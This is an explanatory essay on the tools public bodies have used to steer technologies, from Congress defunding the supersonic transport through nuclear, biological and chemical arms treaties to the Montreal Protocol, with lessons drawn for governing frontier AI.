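# How governments, international bodies and public votes have steered transformative technologies, and what this means for frontier AI

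## The tools of public control and the difficulty of timing

Public steering is action by a government, an international body or an electorate that changes whether, how fast or under what conditions people build a technology. Examples include a parliament refusing to fund an aircraft, a regulator deciding which laboratories may work on human embryos, and an electorate voting to close its country's nuclear power stations. Most technologies develop with little public steering. Engineers, investors and customers decide what to build, and laws follow later, if at all. The exceptions tend to be technologies that affect whole societies, such as nuclear weapons and nuclear power, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, genetic engineering and, in the 2020s, frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the projects that build them.

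### Seven tools

Public bodies have roughly seven tools for steering technology. Public funding is the strongest. The body that votes the budget, usually a legislature, can end a project by declining to pay for it, without needing proof of harm, inspectors or a court. But it can withhold only its own money.

Under a licensing rule, an activity is illegal unless a regulator has approved it beforehand. The legislature writes the rule and an agency applies it. The agency can stop a particular reactor, medicine or experiment before it begins. Delay favours the regulator here, because the applicant has to wait while the agency decides.

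Liability and disclosure rules let a builder start at once. Under liability rules, courts can make the builder pay for harm afterwards. Disclosure rules require it to tell a regulator or the public what it is building and what its safety tests showed. Neither kind of rule stops a project directly, but liability can make a project too expensive to insure, and disclosure can give a regulator the facts it needs to use a stronger power. Several AI laws apply such duties only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

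A treaty between governments can stop an activity in every country that joins, which no national law can do. But it does not bind countries that stay out, and most treaties have no court or police force to enforce them. A treaty's success therefore depends heavily on verification, which means checking that the parties are keeping the agreement, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

Voters at least partly control the next two tools, which are binding votes and advisory votes or panels. A binding vote has legal force and can stop whatever the constitution lets people vote on, from a national programme to a single building permit. It can be more final than any licence, but it ranks this low because voters seldom get one and somebody else often writes the question. Officials may disregard the result of an advisory vote or the recommendations of a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary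 people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question. Neither can stop anything by itself, but both can make a decision politically risky.

A voluntary accord, such as the 2026 White House accord on AI, is the weakest of these tools. It is a published set of promises with no legal penalty for breach, and the only work a company can stop under it is its own.

Two more terms apply to several of these tools. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, and a funding agency, a regulator, a group of states or even the scientists themselves can call one. Preemption occurs when national law overrides state or local law, which allows one public body to stop another from using a tool.

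### The airliner that Congress stopped paying for

The American supersonic transport, or SST, is a clear example of the funding power. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France had already agreed to build the Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had taken options on six of them. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history in the book *Advice and Dissent*, traces the decision to fear of foreign rivals. Officials appeared to realise that the aircraft was premature, but they saw no way out of the competition.

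Kennedy's message to Congress named three dangers that might justify redirecting or ending the project: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not put up with. (A sonic boom is the shock wave of a supersonic aircraft, heard as an explosion along the whole supersonic part of the flight path.) All three happened. Boeing's movable wing proved too heavy, and the aircraft's design weight grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. This raised the expected boom during acceleration from a maximum of 2 pounds per square foot to 3.5. Kennedy's proposal had likened 2.5 to close thunder or an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration exposed the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to much milder booms, averaging 1.3 pounds, eight times a day for five months. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate the booms,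 and almost 5,000 people had filed damage claims.

The executive branch did not act on any of this. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969 and went ahead with development even though both were unfavourable and one recommended ending the contracts.

Congress ended the American supersonic transport (SST) project under pressure from a public campaign that a scientist, William Shurcliff, had largely run from home on evenings and weekends. In 1970 the House of Representatives approved the money by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate refused it by 52 to 41. A compromise kept the project going until March 1971. On 18 March the House voted 218 to 204 against further funds and then, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* recorded, confirmed the decision by 215 to 204 on a roll call. Before the Senate voted, supporters counted 47 for and 49 against, with two senators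 wavering and the Vice President ready to break a tie, according to TIME's *How the SST Died*. On 24 March the Senate rejected an amendment to restore the funds by 51 to 46, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. LCV's *SST*, a campaign group's scorecard entry, put the disputed funding at $134 million for two prototypes. The government had already spent nearly a billion dollars on the project.

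Congress almost reversed its refusal. In May the House voted 201 to 195 to resume funding (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*). A week later the Senate rejected the proposal by 58 to 37. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported that the Senate then agreed, by 92 to 3, to make termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines that had invested.

Congress had refused to fund a supersonic airliner but had not banned one. Boeing could still have built it with its own money, and the refusal ended the project only because no private funding was available to replace the public funds. Even the manufacturers had made only a marginal commercial case, and the Stanford Research Institute had found "no economic justification for an SST program" before the project began. The votes also did not stop the Concorde, which Britain and France went on to complete. A later federal rule against civil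 sonic booms over land did apply to foreign airliners over American territory, as well as domestic ones.

### When the money is private

By contrast, a few private companies build the leading frontier AI models, and they do not need a legislature's vote to continue. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with company guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Not all of this is for frontier AI; about $28 billion of Amazon's spending that quarter fell outside its cloud division. The quarterly total is about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies would spend the cost of the entire SST programme, perhaps $8 billion in today's money, in less than four days.

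So there is no appropriation to refuse. Public money gives a government most control at the research stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts hazardous scientific research among the better-controlled risks because public agencies pay for much of the work and can attach conditions or impose a moratorium. Governments lose most of that control when companies pay for their own research. Investors probably come closest to having the power over frontier AI that Congress had over the SST, since they can end a project, but they answer to no electorate. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they spent more than their businesses brought in and had to draw on reserves or outside capital.

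A government is still a large customer. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using that position to reserve certain federal contracts for models trained to follow a "constitution" (a document of values and rules for the model's behaviour) approved by a randomly selected council of citizens. Frazier expects few companies to turn down such lucrative business. That may be right, but companies could still refuse, and the proposal would then govern only what the government buys. An AI company that lost a federal contract would still have its model and its other customers, unlike a company that lost an SST contract, which had no aircraft to build.

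### Too early to know, too late to change

A public body with a strong tool must still decide when to use it. The standard account of why this is hard is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

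The second half of the dilemma rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, firms and habits grow up around a new technology, and changing it would then disrupt them. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Competition makes entrenchment worse, because rivals who all picture the same future race to reach it and stop exploring alternatives. Since nobody can foresee everything, the remedy is to prefer technologies whose mistakes society can find quickly and correct cheaply, to keep several options open, and to choose the option with low fixed costs when the cost of correction is unknown.

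By these standards frontier AI looks hard to correct. The models run in very large, specialised data centres, and Google alone told investors that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Countries are also competing over AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and rivalry between the United States and China is a theme in many of them. Most scholars in the review decline to call it an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. But a government that fears falling behind has the same reason to continue that Kennedy's officials had in 1963.

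Progress is also fast, which shortens the time between too early and too late to regulate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracked models' "time horizon" on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held and a bill took two years to pass, horizons would be about a hundred times longer when it came into force than when it was drafted.

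In these measurements, the doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could affect the doubling time too.

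In its strict form, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects this conclusion based on the historical record. New technologies often carry familiar risks. Regulators could understand the smoke from a novel factory process before the process matured, because they already knew the chemistry. According to the article, even nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, has a good safety record, because a small number of competent operators run the plants and engineers built in several layers of protection although they could not calculate every risk.

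The SST supports the objection. Officials knew about the sonic boom and the engine noise before Kennedy made the decision, so ignorance was not the main obstacle, though the possible damage to the upper atmosphere emerged later. And Congress stopped the project after eight years of spending, when many interests had formed around it. But the aircraft was still some way from full entrenchment, since no prototype had flown and no airline or airport yet depended on it.

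It is less clear whether frontier AI will be as tractable. The same article lists artificial intelligence among the weakly defined technologies, for which both knowledge and control are poor. The term covers many different activities, so a rule for "artificial intelligence" as a whole will catch too much or too little. Frontier AI is a narrower target. It has few developers, and they need advanced chips, which several of the works in Hatz's review compare to the fissile material that nuclear controls rely on. These features favour control, but they don't make the models' effects easier to foresee.

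### Four questions for every case

We can compare an arms treaty with a town's vote on a data centre by asking what the public body could stop, whether it could see what the builders were doing, whether the decision lasted, and who consented to it.

Congress could stop the American SST and nothing else. It learned a fair amount about the project, though the government was not forthcoming. The more damaging of Nixon's two reviews stayed secret until long after the debate, so members relied on outside scientists. One of them, Richard Garwin, had led that review and testified without releasing it. *The Supersonic Transport* suggests that Congress might well have cancelled the project between 1964 and 1968 if competent critics had had a hearing. The decision to stop the aircraft held after a scare in May 1971.

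Consent is the hardest of the four to settle. The members of Congress who voted were elected, and many had just faced the issue in the 1970 campaign, so they could reasonably claim to speak for the American public, though not for people under the Concorde's flight path. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify them in advance. With frontier AI, those people may live in almost any country, while the legislatures with direct authority over the developers answer to voters in only a few.

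## Nuclear and biological weapons: one failed plan and three treaties

Congress could stop an American airliner project on its own, but stopping a weapon that several countries can build takes a treaty. Governments have tried to negotiate treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons since 1946, with very different results.

### The American plan of 1946

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no other country had one for the next four years. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) recounts that some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb had been warning of an arms race since before it was used. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out controls. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee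 gave the drafting to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power corporation. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, questioned whether inspection could stop countries from building atomic bombs. Mining uranium, refining it and running a reactor look much the same whether the end product is electricity or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions at every stage. The report argued that no inspectorate could keep up with the science or attract good scientists. It proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would also do its own research, so that its staff knew at least as much as any country trying to cheat. Countries could keep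 laboratories and power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", or treated to make it useless for weapons.

Detection would be much simpler if only the authority could lawfully run such plants, because any national plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that no one country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The consultants estimated that a country that seized one would need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs, which would give the others time to respond. But one of their technical premises was wrong, because denaturing of the kind they had in mind is not possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe note.

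President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch kept the authority but left mining and refining to private industry under its supervision. He also added penalties, which the consultants had deliberately not addressed. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, but under Baruch's plan no country could use its veto to escape punishment. Baruch argued that punishment had to be fast because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

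Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention banned making, possessing or using atomic weapons, and gave countries three months from its entry into force to destroy any they had. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Measures to check compliance would come only after the ban, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

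### Inspection first or disarmament first

Either order left one side exposed during the transition. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while American factories went on making bombs. If the United States had then pulled out, it would have lost almost nothing and learned a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

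Gromyko's proposed sequence put the risk on the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs within three months and trust that nobody was building more in secret. They had sent most of their soldiers home after the war and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe.

Splitting the process into small steps could not fully solve this, because the United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, but the Soviet Union could not make the location of a plant secret again after revealing it. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack, since several American generals argued for attacking it before it had a bomb.

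The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could settle some matters by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

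On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the American recommendations by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the vote as a triumph for Baruch and the veto as the only major disagreement left. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

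### Whether a better plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The evidence is strongest on the Soviet side. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials supported international control only as long as they had to give up little for it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up.

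Yet the plan was also badly designed. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. Baruch made the veto his central demand, which gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse and left him little room to compromise. The timing of the uranium survey did more damage because it strengthened the suspicion that the plan would preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan for that reason.

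The design flaws probably explain how the talks failed better than why. Without the veto clause and the early survey, Stalin would still have had a bomb programme and a strong dislike of foreign inspectors. A plan that gave up American bombs early enough to tempt him would have had little chance in Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe find only large changes that might have saved the idea, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders far more frightened of an arms race.

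This is still a judgement about a single case in which nobody made Stalin the better offer, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. American officials also badly overestimated how long their monopoly would last. If they had expected a Soviet bomb by 1949, they would have had more reason to trade the monopoly away while it was still worth something. But they might equally have launched a preventive strike, since better intelligence about the Soviet programme would have strengthened the case for one.

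### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next attempt at a general agreement was less ambitious. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and it left existing arsenals in place. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both gained from preventing others from getting the bomb. Unlike the plans of 1946, the treaty did not require either superpower to give up an advantage to the other.

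The treaty counts five members as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire the weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civil nuclear technology.

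Almost every government has accepted this bargain, but its terms are unequal. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and Israel and Pakistan stayed out too. Inspection is also unequal. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the inspectors' findings for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and those governments may withdraw material from inspection. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer put pressure on the five by threatening to let it lapse.

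The NPT has no automatic punishment of the kind Baruch wanted. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to their governing board, which can refer the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies. A member may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### How nuclear inspectors check a country's accounts

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Several proposals for an international AI agency use the IAEA as their model. Its inspectors' checks, known as safeguards, begin when a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The government also supplies the design of each plant so that inspectors know where material enters, collects and leaves.

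The plant's operator then keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors compare them with what is in the building. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether a container has been opened, though it doesn't prevent anyone from opening it. If the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again.

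The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material should cause alarm using a measure called the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 190 kg. It should end the year with

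120 + 200 − 190 = 130 kg.

Inspectors measure what is there and find 122 kg. The missing 8 kg is one significant quantity, but it does not prove theft, because every measurement contains some error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. Suppose the typical (standard) error is 2 kg, or 1 per cent of the 200 kg that passed through the plant. The gap is then four times the typical error. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall that large only about once in 30,000 balances, so the inspectors would demand an explanation.

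The same method works less well at a large commercial reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Such a plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and would hide a loss of 8 kg. Calculating the balance every month would reduce the error to about 7 kg per balance, which is still too large for inspectors to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably. A patient thief could also take a little each month. Inspectors at these plants therefore rely much more on constant presence, cameras and instruments built into the production line. The consultants of 1946 had worried about these plants in particular and wanted no country to run one.

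The speed of detection matters as much as the quantity of material diverted. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes a cheating country has already built and tested every other part of the bomb and lacks only the nuclear material. Detection should therefore take no longer than turning the diverted material into bomb parts. That conversion takes one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, but perhaps a week or ten days for plutonium metal. The agency's usual goal for separated plutonium is to detect a diversion within a month, so even when the system works as intended, a well-prepared government could finish the bomb parts before inspectors detect the diversion. Inspectors can then only raise the alarm, since they have no power to seize material or close a plant.

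### The record since 1970

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine have them: the five the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

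It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Countries that did not want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign, and this kind of self-selection complicates any statistical study of treaties. American and Soviet security guarantees also reduced the demand for national arsenals, and American pressure stopped at least two allied programmes, in South Korea and Taiwan. The best reason to give the treaty a substantial share of the credit seems to be inspection, which let governments show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb and so made it safer for the neighbours to hold back too.

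Iraq exposed the largest gap in the original system, which was that inspectors checked only what a state chose to show them. Iraq was a member of the NPT, inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material, and the accounts of that material were more or less in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, new inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings on a site that the IAEA had been visiting for years.

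In response, the IAEA's members agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors may visit undeclared places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. This lets the agency look for what a country has left out of its declaration. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s the IAEA could conclude for 72 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed in 60 others. For 45 countries with no Additional Protocol in force, it could vouch only for what they had declared.

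North Korea showed that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. The accounting method worked in 1992, when IAEA laboratories analysed samples from North Korea's plants and found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and in 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The other members had years of warning but did not agree on any response strong enough to stop the programme.

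### Iran and the arms treaties in 2026

Iran poses a different problem, because inspectors knew what it had and then lost track of it. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that shortly before the attack, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. That contains roughly 260 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs require. The significant quantity of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is 25 kg, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

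Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the uranium was still unaccounted for and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never allowed it to inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the terms of the plutonium example, inspectors have an opening figure but no closing one, and the opening figure, now a year and a half old, is becoming less useful.

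A second war began on 28 February 2026 and has also hit nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspection. Both statements can be true. Iran may well be hiding material, but a government that expects more air strikes also has the Soviet Union's old reason for not telling foreigners where its uranium is. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and have so far deprived the outside world of its best source of information about what remains.

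The promise of disarmament is also in difficulty. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit. NPT members hold a conference about every five years to review progress, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. The nuclear powers were therefore in a weak position to ask for patience at the 2026 conference. The NPT bargain has lasted more than fifty years, but the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their side of it much less convincingly than the other members, whose restraint depends on it.

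### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It goes further than the NPT because it forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, with no exception for states that already had them. But it has no inspectors, no mandatory reporting and no agency comparable to the IAEA. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

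The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, broke the ban from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while developing weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

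Defectors and political change exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The same year, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson began an investigation in Sverdlovsk, which showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that lay downwind of the laboratory on a single day. For well over a decade, one of the convention's main sponsors had run probably the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the other members had no way to prove it.

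The lack of checks also meant that countries that complied could not prove it. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed it. There were no inspectors to confirm that the programme had ended, though inspectors might not have persuaded them.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors and a countable stockpile

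The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, combines a complete ban with an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watched. They must also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW inspects a selection of these.

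Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023, and the OPCW confirmed that every declared stockpile was gone. No other treaty has eliminated a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction under international inspection. The original deadline was 2007 and the latest permitted extension ran to 2012, so even a rich country that wanted to comply finished 11 years after the extended deadline.

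The OPCW could confirm only that governments had destroyed the chemical weapons they declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. But in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia said in 2017 that it had finished destroying its chemical weapons. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of a type first developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed the Russian state. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can demand a search of any site there at short notice, called a challenge inspection, but no member has ever done so. Governments may fear that the other country would demand an inspection in return, or that a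 search finding nothing would clear a guilty country.

Even so, much of the large difference between the two conventions comes from the materials. An army needs chemical agents by the tonne, and many of the most dangerous have almost no peaceful use in such quantities. Inspectors can count shells and drums and watch them being burned. A biological programme can start from a single vial and grow what it needs within weeks, in the same steel tanks used to make vaccines. Inspectors therefore have no warning threshold for biological agents equivalent to the 8 kg used for plutonium.

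Politics also mattered. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defence laboratories. The first objection was probably right about a determined cheat with a small laboratory. It is less convincing for a programme the size of Biopreparat, whose large production plants would have been hard to explain to any visitor who knew what a vaccine factory needs.

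## The ozone treaty and why most treaties do less

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It was meant to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. It had to change what private companies sold to ordinary customers, whereas most of what the weapons treaties control belongs to governments.

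### From a warning to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, worked out how CFCs destroy ozone. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom survives the reaction that destroys an ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands. In IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, one of the discoverers recalls that they took the finding to policymakers and the news media because they saw no other way to make society act.

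Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they endangered health. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) interprets the pledge as a list of conditions that the company presumably expected would never be met. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed its members to do research and share information but did not limit any chemicals. It was a framework convention, a treaty that sets up cooperation and leaves limits to later agreements called protocols.

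Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Its scientists had at first assumed their instruments were broken. NASA then found the same thinning in its satellite data, which had sat in an archive for years because quality-control software had flagged the readings as errors. According to Third Bit, industry resistance collapsed within two years. Twenty-four countries signed the protocol in Montreal in September 1987.

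Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements that same month, and the results came out just afterwards. CFCs were also well entrenched by then. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) values the threatened industries at more than $350 billion in today's money in the United States alone. Collingridge's reasoning implies that both the lack of proof and the entrenched industries should have made it hard for governments to act.

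### How the treaty works

The original cuts were modest. Under the 1987 text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 2*, members had to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. The treaty only froze the use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

The limits covered production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. If the treaty had limited only production, a country could have closed its factories and imported the same gases.

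The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. UNEP's *Article 4* originally gave members a year from when the treaty took effect to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They were later to ban imports of products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members also agreed to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged this impractical and members never adopted it, according to the economist Scott Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. A non-member could avoid the bans by keeping to the treaty's limits and supplying data to prove it.

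Members later tightened these rules. Since 1993 they have had to ban exports of CFCs and halons to non-members, as well as imports from them. In the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, a country that has joined the treaty but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so each new set of controls comes with a ban on trade with countries that have not accepted it.

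Poorer countries got more time and, from 1990, money. More than 140 developing countries, each using no more than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person, could wait an extra ten years before starting their cuts. A Multilateral Fund pays their costs of complying. Rich countries finance it according to the United Nations scale of contributions. Barrett reports that the fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, and Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues count more than 8,600 projects.

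Three expert panels report regularly to the members on the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can tell governments which substitutes are ready.

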